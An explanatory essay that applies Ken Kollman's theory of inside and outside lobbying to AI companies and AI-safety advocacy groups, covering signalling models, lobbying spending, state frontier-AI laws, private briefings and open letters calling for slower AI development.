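# Inside and outside lobbying: Ken Kollman's theory applied to AI companies and AI advocacy groups

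## Kollman's theory of when groups appeal to the public

Lobbying is the attempt to influence what public officials decide. Companies, trade unions, charities and campaign groups lobby both privately, by talking to officials or their staff, and through the public, by urging citizens to write to their legislators, march, or vote with an issue in mind. AI companies and groups that want tighter AI regulation do both. They meet officials, publish open letters, and run public and electoral campaigns.

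Political scientists were asking why groups choose inside or outside lobbying well before AI became a lobbying issue, and a common starting point is Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998). In it, he set out to explain why and when interest group leaders in Washington try to mobilise the public over a decision in Congress.

Kollman defines inside lobbying as direct contact between a group's representatives and officials or their staff, including through meetings, memos and draft text for a bill. Outside lobbying is an attempt by a group's leaders to mobilise citizens outside the policymaking community to contact or pressure the officials inside it. Kollman includes publicising the group's positions, mobilising constituents and demonstrating. The distinction depends on who applies the pressure. A chief executive who telephones a senator is lobbying inside, but if she buys a newspaper advertisement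 asking readers to telephone the senator, she is lobbying outside, even if her message is the same. Citizens who write to Congress without being asked are not part of outside lobbying, even if a group benefits, because the definition requires a deliberate effort by its leaders.

Kollman (1993), in the dissertation *Outside lobbying*, argued that groups appeal to the public to give elected officials evidence that voters will punish them. Kollman described an earlier literature that attributed public appeals mostly to a group's internal needs, such as building its membership, or to its organisational culture. Other scholars saw the appeals as a respectable cover for quieter influence through campaign money and exchanged favours.

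### Popularity and salience

The theory depends on the distinction between popularity and salience. Popularity is the share of the public that favours a policy. Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others, especially when they vote. Suppose 80% of a district would tell a pollster that they favour stricter labelling of some product, but almost none of them will remember how their representative voted on it. She can vote against the labelling at little risk, though she might not dare to oppose even a 55% majority on an issue that decides how people vote.

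Officials can learn from polls how popular a policy is. Gary McKissick explains in a review of *Outside Lobbying* that they find it harder to judge salience, or how much people care at a given moment, which is less certain and more changeable. A group that knows something about salience therefore has information officials want, because it helps them estimate whether a vote will hurt them at the next election.

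Research on politicians gives this premise only partial support. Butler, in *How well do politicians understand what matters to voters?*, reports on a survey of more than 850 politicians in four countries. Given a pair of issues, they correctly picked the one that mattered more to voters over two-thirds of the time, where guessing would have got half right. (The researchers measured importance by the share of citizens who expressed any opinion on the issue.) Butler also notes that several earlier studies found politicians' on-the-spot estimates of public opinion to be no better than those of ordinary citizens. This evidence suggests that officials know somewhat more about salience, and somewhat less about popularity, than Kollman's account implies. The conflict is limited, because an official who cares how popular a bill is can look up a poll before she votes, and an on-the-spot estimate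 does not capture what she would know by then. Officials also got up to a third of these simple comparisons wrong, so groups still have many misjudgments of salience to correct.

Politicians also tended to underrate the salience of issues that mattered little to them personally, and of issues on which they knew that voters disagreed with them. Butler's example is the British Liberal Democrats, who in 2010 abandoned a pledge not to raise tuition fees. The decision was plainly unpopular and students protested in large numbers, yet many of the people involved believed that voters would in the end judge the party on matters like the economy. This is a problem for groups that lobby from outside, because the officials who most underrate an issue's salience may also have the strongest motive to explain away the evidence of it.

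### Signalling, with a worked example

Kollman calls the first role of outside lobbying signalling, which means showing officials that constituents care about an issue. Every group wants officials to believe this about its issue, whether or not it is true, so a lobbyist's word alone is weak evidence. A costly signal can help. This is an action that is informative because it would not be worth taking if the sender's claim were false. Kollman modelled this as a formal signalling game. The example below uses invented numbers and is much simpler than his model.

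A group wants a legislator to support a bill. She knows from polls that her voters favour it, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that they care enough for it to affect their votes. She will support the bill only if she comes to believe that chance is above 50%. The group knows whether the voters care, and winning is worth 10 to it. It can try to get 5,000 constituents to write to her. If the voters care, one appeal to a mailing list may be enough, and the letters cost 4. If they do not, the group has to find people, draft the text for them and chase them until they sign, and the letters cost 15.

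| Situation | Cost of 5,000 letters | Net gain to the group if the legislator acts on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters care | 4 | 6 |
| Voters do not care | 15 | −5 |
| Voters do not care, and letters have become cheap | 6 | 4 |

If the letters cost 4 for a group whose voters care and 15 for a group whose voters do not, the first group gains 6 by producing them. The second would lose 5 even if the letters worked, so it stays quiet. The legislator can work this out, so she concludes that voters care and acts if 5,000 letters arrive, and concludes that they do not care if none arrive. Her conclusion does not depend on how well the letters are written or whether she reads them.

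Suppose the cost of producing letters from indifferent voters falls to 6, perhaps because a contractor can produce them in bulk. A group with indifferent voters would now gain 4 if she believed its letters, so it has a reason to send them too. But if both kinds of group send letters, receiving them doesn't change her initial estimate of 30%, and she ignores them. A group whose voters do care can still produce letters for 4, but it no longer gains anything from them and has no reason to send them.

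The breakdown could also be partial. If she sometimes acted when her estimate was exactly 50%, there would be another stable outcome, in which groups with indifferent voters send letters three times in seven and she acts on 60% of the batches she receives. Letters would then be worth something, though much less than before.

In the example, letters are informative because they cost less than the prize of 10 if voters care and more than 10 if they do not. A larger prize can therefore make letters uninformative, just as cheaper letters can. If winning were worth 20, a group with indifferent voters would be willing to pay the original 15 for letters. The legislator's initial belief also matters. If she had thought it 60% likely that voters cared, she would have supported the bill without any letters, and the group could have saved its money.

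When voters are indifferent to a group's cause, the group may still produce astroturf, which is manufactured activity made to look like spontaneous public support, if it can afford to. The theory allows for astroturf but predicts that officials will discount any tactic that has become easy to fake. This gives groups with real support a reason to look for tactics that are still hard to fake.

### Conflict expansion

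The second role is conflict expansion, which means drawing more of the public into a dispute and making them care more about it. E. E. Schattschneider had already argued in 1960 that whoever is losing a private dispute has a motive to involve outsiders, because a group that cannot persuade legislators in private may do better once voters are watching.

In the worked example, expansion would turn indifferent voters into voters who care. The group could then produce its letters for 4 instead of 15, and since the win is worth 10, it would spend up to 6 on the advertising or organising needed to rouse those voters. The letters would also be truthful by the time they arrived. The two roles reinforce each other. A campaign that rouses voters makes a convincing signal cheaper to send, and a large demonstration meant for legislators also draws the attention of other citizens, some of whom then join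 in.

Expansion carries a risk that signalling alone does not, because a group cannot choose who hears its appeal. Opponents who had not been following the bill may start to follow it, and they may be more numerous or angrier than the group's supporters. If rousing the public cut the group's chance of winning from certainty to 60%, the prize would be worth 6 on average, and after spending 4 on the letters the group should spend no more than 2 on rousing the public. Expansion can also endanger a compromise, because officials can find a quiet bargain hard to defend once supporters on both sides demand everything they want. A group that already has most of what it asked for in the draft therefore has good reason not to mobilize its members.

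McKissick's main reservation is about how the two roles, signalling and conflict expansion, fit together. The formal signalling model works only if salience is fixed, so that the group reports it without affecting it. But lobbying may well change salience, at least for part of the public, and McKissick observes that this may often be its purpose. Kollman acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic. He responds by separating the roles, using the model to explain signalling and conflict expansion to explain lobbying's effect on voters.

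This division of labour is reasonable, but the signalling game leaves out a question that matters to the official. If she receives 5,000 letters, they may reflect existing concern or concern that the campaign created last week. Both are real, but she faces the voters in, say, eighteen months, and concern that the campaign created may have faded by then unless someone keeps paying to maintain it.

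### What Kollman found

For his book, Kollman interviewed more than 90 interest group leaders and policymakers active on issues ranging from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor. He had already used this method in his dissertation, which covered more than 60 groups. For the dissertation, he asked leaders for their official positions on policy issues and the tactics they had used on specific ones, then compared their answers with public opinion data to see whether groups with popular positions behaved differently.

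Groups that generally agreed with public opinion tended to use outside lobbying more extensively than other groups, and Kollman concludes in the book that leaders most often appeal to the public when they perceive widespread support for their position. This fits a theory about salience because signaling salience helps a group only if voters are on its side. If a group with an unpopular position persuades a legislator that her constituents care deeply about the issue, it gives her a reason to vote against the group's position.

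The finding also counts against the rival explanations. If groups went public chiefly to recruit, the general public's views should matter little, since a group with a minority cause can recruit from that minority. If they went public to fake support, the groups that lacked support should be the most eager to do so. Kollman's tests went against both predictions and suggested that leaders were taking advantage of preferences the public already had.

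Kollman also reports many exceptions, which he uses more to refine the theory than to excuse it. Conflict expansion is one reason to expect them, since a group that is losing in private has little to protect and may gamble on a wider fight even when the polls are against it. Another is that the relevant public is seldom the whole country. A position that most Americans reject may be popular, and strongly felt, among the voters of the few legislators who will decide the matter. Drawing on Kollman, Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026), in *Can interest groups shape public opinion?*, note that the choice to go public also depends on the stage of legislation and on how popular a group's proposal is compared with the status quo. A proposal with middling support may be worth taking to the public if people like the current arrangements even less.

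A correlation between popularity and public appeals could arise because the campaigns make the positions popular. Hartmann and colleagues' own survey experiment bears on this possibility and on conflict expansion. They ran it in May and June 2022 with 9,000 people, half in Germany and half in the United Kingdom. Respondents read about either a subsidy for buying electric cars or a tax on carbon emissions. The researchers varied the medium (plain text, a flyer or a video) and the support described (no named supporter, Greenpeace alone, or Greenpeace with a coalition, a protest or both). They then asked respondents how they would vote in a referendum and invited them to co-sign a letter, which the researchers forwarded to the responsible minister.

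For the car subsidy, the messages raised both support and letter-signing. A flyer that named no group did about as well as one from Greenpeace or a broad coalition. For the carbon tax, which would cost respondents money, the effects were few and inconsistent. So campaigns can shift opinion in the short term, but on this evidence they do so unreliably and mainly when the policy is already appealing. This makes it less likely that Kollman reversed cause and effect.

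Hartmann and colleagues asked people to rate the importance of the car subsidy from 0 to 10, before and after the message, and found no shift in this measure of salience. Messages that named a group did, however, raise people's estimates of the share of the public in favour by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. The researchers take the lack of change in salience as a challenge to the view that groups campaign to make citizens pay attention.

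It challenges conflict expansion in particular, but I think it was a hard test, because the study deliberately used two policies that were already prominent and showed each respondent a single message once.

The experiment did not try to reproduce a little-known dispute that organisers and news coverage press on people for months, which is closer to what Kollman had in mind. The results also do not test signalling, which relies on voters who already care, so the campaign does not need to change their minds.

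### Whether it works

Kollman's central finding is about when groups appeal to the public, not whether they then win. The best evidence on winning comes from the European Union. De Bruycker and Beyers (2018), in *Lobbying strategies and success*, studied 78 policy proposals using media coverage and more than 200 interviews with people who had worked on them. Outside lobbying was not inherently more or less successful than inside lobbying. It led to success when the lobbyist's position had popular support in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition with other interest groups.

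The condition about popularity fits Kollman's theory well, though endorsement in the media is not the same as support in a poll. An earlier article by De Bruycker drew on interviews with 143 interest group representatives, who rated their own influence on EU legislation, and with over 90 European Commission experts. It found that groups with popular positions did substantially better when they worked through the media, while those with unpopular positions generally did better lobbying behind the scenes. Business groups were no more influential than civil society groups, and the two used similar strategies.

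The value of coalitions is harder to reconcile with the German and British experiment, in which a coalition persuaded the public no better than Greenpeace did alone. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that coalitions may affect policymakers and the public differently. That would make sense if a coalition acts as a signal, since organisations with conflicting interests are hard to bring together, and officials are more likely than casual readers to know this. However, none of the EU evidence is experimental. Lobbyists choose their tactics with some idea of their chances, so a group that joins a coalition and goes to the press may have chosen an issue on which it was already likely to win.

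### The "inside game" and the "outside game"

People who campaign on AI safety use the similar-sounding terms "inside game", for working within the institutions they hope to change, and "outside game", for putting pressure on those institutions from outside. These terms describe whether someone works inside or outside an institution, whereas Kollman's describe how a group reaches an official, and the two distinctions do not always match.

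A safety researcher who takes a job at an AI company is playing the inside game, but she is not lobbying anyone in government. A protest organiser who briefs a legislator's staff is doing inside lobbying, even if he is usually seen as part of the outside game. A campaign that presses an AI company to change its policies is part of the outside game, but it is not outside lobbying because it does not target officials.

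## Direct contact with officials

A lobbyist who meets an official can explain how a technology works, offer wording for a bill, and help her defend a decision afterwards. On AI, lobbyists have put much of their effort into explaining. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that in 2024 they were bringing slides and briefing papers to lawmakers and their staff. Craig Albright, chief lobbyist of a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said this education was his group's main activity. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, thought it worked because lobbyists built trust by offering to answer technical questions instead of asking for a vote.

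Officials value the help because their small staffs have to cover every subject that comes before Congress, and few staffers know how an AI model is built. Academics and nonprofits could also help, but they told the same reporters that they lacked the computing power to keep up with the companies.

This information can be harder to check than the information about salience in Kollman's theory. An official who misjudges how much voters care may find out at the next election, but she may never learn whether a lobbyist was right that some safety test was impractical. The fear of losing access discourages lobbyists from lying outright, but they can still mislead her by choosing which true statements to make. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who works on AI, said people constantly told him in meetings that America should not copy the European Union, and that he had heard nobody defend the EU's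 approach.

Lobbyists save officials work by supplying draft text, and a few words of it can matter a great deal. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* alleges that Meta tried to get a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given its industry total immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, so this is an opponent's account of private negotiations.

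Political cover is a reason an official can give if someone attacks her decision. A poll showing broad support can provide it, and so can a company's endorsement of rules that the company will have to follow.

### What the companies spend and on what

US companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
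| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, whole year | just under 3 | 3.1 | 26.29 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.2 | 1.97 | 5.99 |
| July–September 2026 | combined figure only | combined figure only | 5.9 |

OpenAI's total for 2025 comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and Meta's comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which reports that Meta outspent every other company in any industry. In each quarter of 2026, Meta spent more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year. But the two AI companies' spending was growing faster. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, less than 25% of what it spent a year later.

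Third-quarter spending is less clear. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia combined, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the separate figures in Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to only $4.4 million. The two counts probably include different things, so the combined total is an unreliable basis for estimating any one company's third-quarter spending.

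The subjects Anthropic lobbied on followed its disputes with the government. Early in 2026 it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it reported lobbying on defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the company's lobbying subjects that quarter, and reports that its lobbyists met members of Congress and officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. A company may therefore spend more on lobbying because it is in trouble, so the rise in Anthropic's spending does not necessarily mean that its influence has grown.

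OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure in both quarters, and on privacy in the second. Meta reported lobbying on more issues in the first half of the year, including children's online safety, privacy, encryption, copyright, chips, AI transparency and energy. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Meta had roughly one lobbyist for every six members of Congress in late 2025.

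In October, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Competition law generally forbids rival firms to agree to hold back their output, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned that it might prevent the coordinated pause in AI development that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. The administration's term "moat-digging" means protecting the companies' lead from competitors. Companies worried about safety and companies worried about new rivals could both make this request, so an official can infer little about their motives from the request alone.

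The disclosures leave out most of what one would need to judge influence. A filing lists the subjects and bills lobbied on and the chambers and agencies contacted, but it need not name the officials the lobbyists met or state whether the company supported or opposed a bill. A company that lists "AI safety standards" could be lobbying for stronger or weaker ones. The federal forms also need not cover lobbying in the states or most appeals to the public, and an executive who spends less than a fifth of her time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist. That exemption leaves a large gap, because chief executives do some of the most important lobbying themselves. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI met the Speaker of the House, the Senate minority leader and Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

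### OpenAI's requests and the laws that followed

One way to look for a company's influence is to compare what it requested with what legislators passed. OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act is an early case. In June 2023 TIME published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, including a seven-page paper OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. The draft Act reserved its main duties for "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, because it thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.

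The law that the EU adopted in 2024 matches both requests. It classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, in hiring or policing for example, and deals with AI-generated content through labelling and disclosure. But it also puts duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. It is unclear whether OpenAI's paper changed the outcome, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction and the Commission had already chosen to regulate by use in its first proposal, in April 2021.

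OpenAI's campaign in the American states is better documented, partly because Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer who runs it, has talked about it. He calls the plan "reverse federalism". In May 2026, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described it as a backup for an industry that could not get the federal law it wanted. If enough large states passed near-identical laws, they would amount to a national standard. Lehane said he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws.

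In late 2025, California and New York passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report incidents, but create little new legal liability. Politico says that both laws followed substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists and largely reflect the company's preferences. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law's definitions, thresholds and structure closely follow those of the other two. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

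Illinois went further than the others by requiring independent audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay an outside auditor to check their compliance each year, starting in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are small for companies of this size, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

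On July 15, about a week after the signing, Lehane (2026) listed what OpenAI wanted other states to copy in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He also warned states not to take on national security decisions or highly technical reviews, which he thought belonged with the federal government. The three laws fit this list well, but he wrote it after they had passed. OpenAI may have accepted the audits in particular because Illinois was likely to require them anyway. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that has clashed with OpenAI, told Politico that he would have expected the company to push for an Illinois law without audits. He called its endorsement of the bill a pleasant surprise.

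The better evidence of influence comes from bills that were weakened. Calvin says OpenAI worked to weaken California's law, helped persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto a stricter version in 2024, and got New York's bill cut back by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's. Lehane says governors were the most useful people to talk to because they worried about losing AI business. Newsom's office denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions. They all have reasons to slant their accounts, since a lobbyist benefits from looking powerful and a governor from looking independent. But the claim that access to governors mattered is more believable because Lehane and Calvin, who are opponents, agree on it. It is harder to say how much that access changed the laws, since the governors had their own economic reasons for wanting lighter rules.

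OpenAI has since taken a similar approach to chatbots. It negotiated over California's "Adam's Law", which commemorates a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) links those negotiations to the company's new strategy in the states.

### Whether companies control the information

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten pointed to industry influence over academics, and nine to companies' management of the information officials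 receive. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. These findings are informed opinion about where to look for capture and don't measure how much there is.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the worry about information. US agencies often invite written comments before they make a rule, and they publish most of them. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI. They dropped very short submissions and copies from mass campaigns, which earlier research had found to have little measurable effect on final rules, as the theory of costly signals would predict. They then used software to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

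Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. This suggests that companies were not capturing regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited far more legal and government sources than individual firms did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them.

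Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. The study counts citations, but a company describing its own unpublished systems may have nothing to cite, even if no one else has the relevant information. The study also covers only public comments. If companies have an informational advantage, they are more likely to use it in private briefings like those Krovi and Albright described.

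### Advocacy groups in private meetings

Groups that want tighter regulation hold private briefings too. Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, meet British lawmakers one by one, explain the danger and ask for public support. They had briefed more than 70 by May 2025 and later more than 140. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

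Anyone can count these names, which gives ControlAI firmer evidence than most inside lobbyists have. The lawmakers took a position in public, but it is unclear how many would have done so without a briefing, and those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. Most of the lawmakers who signed also have little control over what the government puts before Parliament.

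The French Center for AI Safety, CeSIA, works mainly with the government. About 70% of its work is private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker. Its co-founder argues that this suits France, where the president is powerful, the main AI legislation comes from Brussels, and two or three people in the executive matter more than the whole parliament. He accepts that briefing legislators makes more sense in Britain, where ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can put pressure on them.

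He also argues for patience. In his experience, an organisation that insists on delivering an urgent message at the first meeting can lose the relationship, while one that helps an adviser with her current work may later get a call about the risks it cares about. Sometimes the help is political cover. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French respondents favoured "red lines" for AI (limits that no developer may cross) by nine to one, and it uses the result to tell advisers that they can safely back the idea. CeSIA also says it got questions on whistleblower protection and risk thresholds added to an international reporting framework for AI companies.

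A critic who works in French AI policy doubts that CeSIA's actions produced the outcomes for which it takes partial credit. He adds that private work gets no public criticism, so bad advice can continue unnoticed and damage other groups' access to the same few officials. CeSIA replies that its concrete claims concern documents that people can check now or will soon be able to. Those documents can show that an official text contains CeSIA's wording, but not that the text would have been weaker without it. CeSIA also tracks how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite what they already find acceptable. If so, a high count could mean that CeSIA has adapted its recommendations to what officials already accept.

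Trusted advisers may soften their message, because those whose access depends on being useful have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. CeSIA's co-founder concedes that advisers must at some point say what they believe or become sycophants. He also acknowledges that an election can end access to the executive. Support in a legislature or among the public takes longer to build, but it does not depend on a particular minister staying in office.

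### Why inside spending is a poor measure of influence

Private influence can also depend on what a group might do in public. Wolton (2016), in *Lobbying, Inside and Out*, models this with three players: an official who wants to change a policy, a group that agrees with her, and an opposing group that wants to keep it. Each group is either strong, meaning that lobbying takes few of its resources, or weak. Each group knows whether it is strong, but the official does not.

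The game starts in private, with each group telling the official how strong it is. A group can spend money on inside lobbying to back up its claim. The official then writes a bill, whose size ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full reform she wants). Next, the opposing group decides whether to campaign publicly against the bill. If it doesn't, the bill becomes law. If it does, she can drop the bill, defend it alone, or ask the friendly group to campaign for it, which halves her own cost but fails if the group refuses. A bill she defends has some chance of passing.

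Suppose that chance is 60% and defending a bill alone costs her 0.2 (all numbers here are invented). A public campaign costs a strong opponent 0.18 and a weak one 0.5. The campaign cuts the bill's chances by 40 points, so it saves the opponent 0.4 times the size of the bill. This is always less than a weak group's cost, so a weak group never campaigns. A strong group will accept a bill of up to 0.45, because 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, and will fight anything larger. If the official knows that her opponent is strong, she can pass a compromise of 0.45 for certain, or fight for full reform and expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. She therefore compromises, and the opponent removes more than half of the reform without running a campaign.

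Inside spending can help an official tell a strong opponent from a weak one that wants to seem strong. A strong opponent that proves its strength loses 0.45. Otherwise it loses 0.6 on average to the full reform and spends 0.18 on a campaign, for a total of 0.78, so it would benefit from spending any amount up to 0.33 on proof. Lobbying that costs a strong group 0.33 would cost a weak one about 0.92, which is more than the 0.55 it would gain from a successful bluff. Inside spending therefore goes with influence in this case.

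Small changes break the link. If a campaign cost the strong group 0.35, it would tolerate a bill of 0.875 and gain only 0.075 by proving its strength. A weak group would gain 0.125 by bluffing, so it could match anything the strong group was willing to spend, and the official would learn nothing from spending. The link also breaks at the original costs if the official is already 95% sure that her opponent is strong. She then offers the compromise whatever the group spends, and a very influential group may report no spending.

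Among friendly groups, weak ones may even spend more on inside lobbying than strong ones. A strong ally encourages the official to propose a bigger bill, but she then expects it to help pay for the fight, so it has no reason to spend money proving that it can. When inside spending does distinguish weak allies from strong ones in the model, the weak ones spend to show that they have little money to contribute.

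Wolton points to a 1999 ranking of the 25 interest groups that members of Congress and their staff considered most powerful. Only four were also among the top 25 spenders on lobbying. In a later version of the paper, from 2019, Wolton interprets inside spending somewhat more clearly, associating it with compromise and therefore with the influence of groups that defend the status quo.

In the model, public campaigns by opponents of change are easier to interpret. A group that has already won a compromise has no reason to pay for a campaign, so if it campaigns, the official must have gone ahead with a bill the group could not accept. A loud campaign against a bill can therefore be a sign that private bargaining failed, even if the campaign defeats the bill. The inference is weaker outside the model because the model ends after a single bill, while a real company may campaign against a bill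 it expects to pass so that the next legislature takes its threats more seriously.

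## Open letters

In Kollman's terms, an open letter combines inside and outside lobbying. It is often addressed to an official and makes a request that a lobbyist could have made in a private memo. But the organisers publish it so that journalists and voters will read it too, and Kollman counts publicising a group's position as outside lobbying.

Most signatories of open letters are experts, employees or organisations. An official may find it useful to learn from their signatures what informed people believe about a danger. But outside lobbying, in Kollman's theory, shows officials whether voters care about an issue, and a senator from South Dakota does not depend on the votes of AI researchers in San Francisco.

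Signing also usually demands little of the signer, and almost any cause can find a thousand people willing to add their names to a web page. Taylor (2023) reported on a July 2023 letter in which more than 1,370 signatories rejected the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity. Three years later, 1,376 AI company employees had signed a letter warning that AI might outrun human control. An official who only counted signatures would conclude that the two positions had about equal support. To learn more, she has to ask who signed, what they risked by signing, whether they told her anything new, and what they wanted her to do.

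### The letters of 2023

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

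The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Signing was easy for them because it contained no request for a particular policy.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in a speech to the European Parliament that September, but it cannot have prompted the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier. The statement's effect on Britain is harder to judge. The British government announced an international AI safety summit about a week after the statement, but the prime minister had met the heads of the same three companies in person a few days before the statement. Judging by the dates, inside lobbying could have prompted the summit as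 easily as the statement could.

### Three recent letters compared

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier | Coalition letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 22 October 2025 | 28 July 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Signatories at publication | More than 700 scientists and public figures | 1,134 employees of AI companies | 20 organisations and 5 individuals |
| Addressed to | Nobody in particular | The US government | The leaders and members of the US Senate |
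| Request | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Help to build the tools for slowing AI development | Binding federal safety standards, independent audits and no override of stronger state laws |

The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, an adviser to the Pope, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump.

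Most of these people had little to lose by signing, and officials already knew that many AI scientists were worried. The signatories' political range was new information, since few causes attract both Bannon and the Sussexes. It provides weak evidence about the issue's popularity and very little about its salience. Members of the public could sign too, and more than 100,000 had done so by the end of 2025. Even if all of them were Americans, that would be about 230 per House district. The Future of Life Institute checks signatures on its open letters by email and filters out duplicates, so an official can be fairly sure that the signatories are real people, but not that they will remember the issue when they vote.

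The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and the United States had adopted no such ban by December 2026.

### What AI company employees asked for

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had better information than most people who signed the earlier letters. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately control the speed of the most advanced automated AI development. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

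Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on 28 July to 1,224 the next day, 1,324 when Willison wrote about it on 2 August, and 1,376 in a Deseret News (2026) opinion piece of 12 August. More than four-fifths of those 1,376 people had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the names before publication.

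The risk of signing depended on the employer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which made signing safe for their staff. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. People may sign more readily when their employer approves, though Anthropic also attracts recruits who already worry about AI risk.

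Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Their anonymity suggests that some employees expected to be penalized for signing, which makes the named signatures more informative. The anonymous ones are less useful to an official because she cannot check who signed.

A modest request also made the letter easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, welcomed the letter but thought it was "softpedaling". He complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either the security failures of that summer or the end of humanity. He would have preferred a plain statement that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also liked that wording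 better, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. The milder wording drew broader support, but an official can infer less from it. She learns that more than a thousand employees want a plan for slowing down, but not how many of them would use it now.

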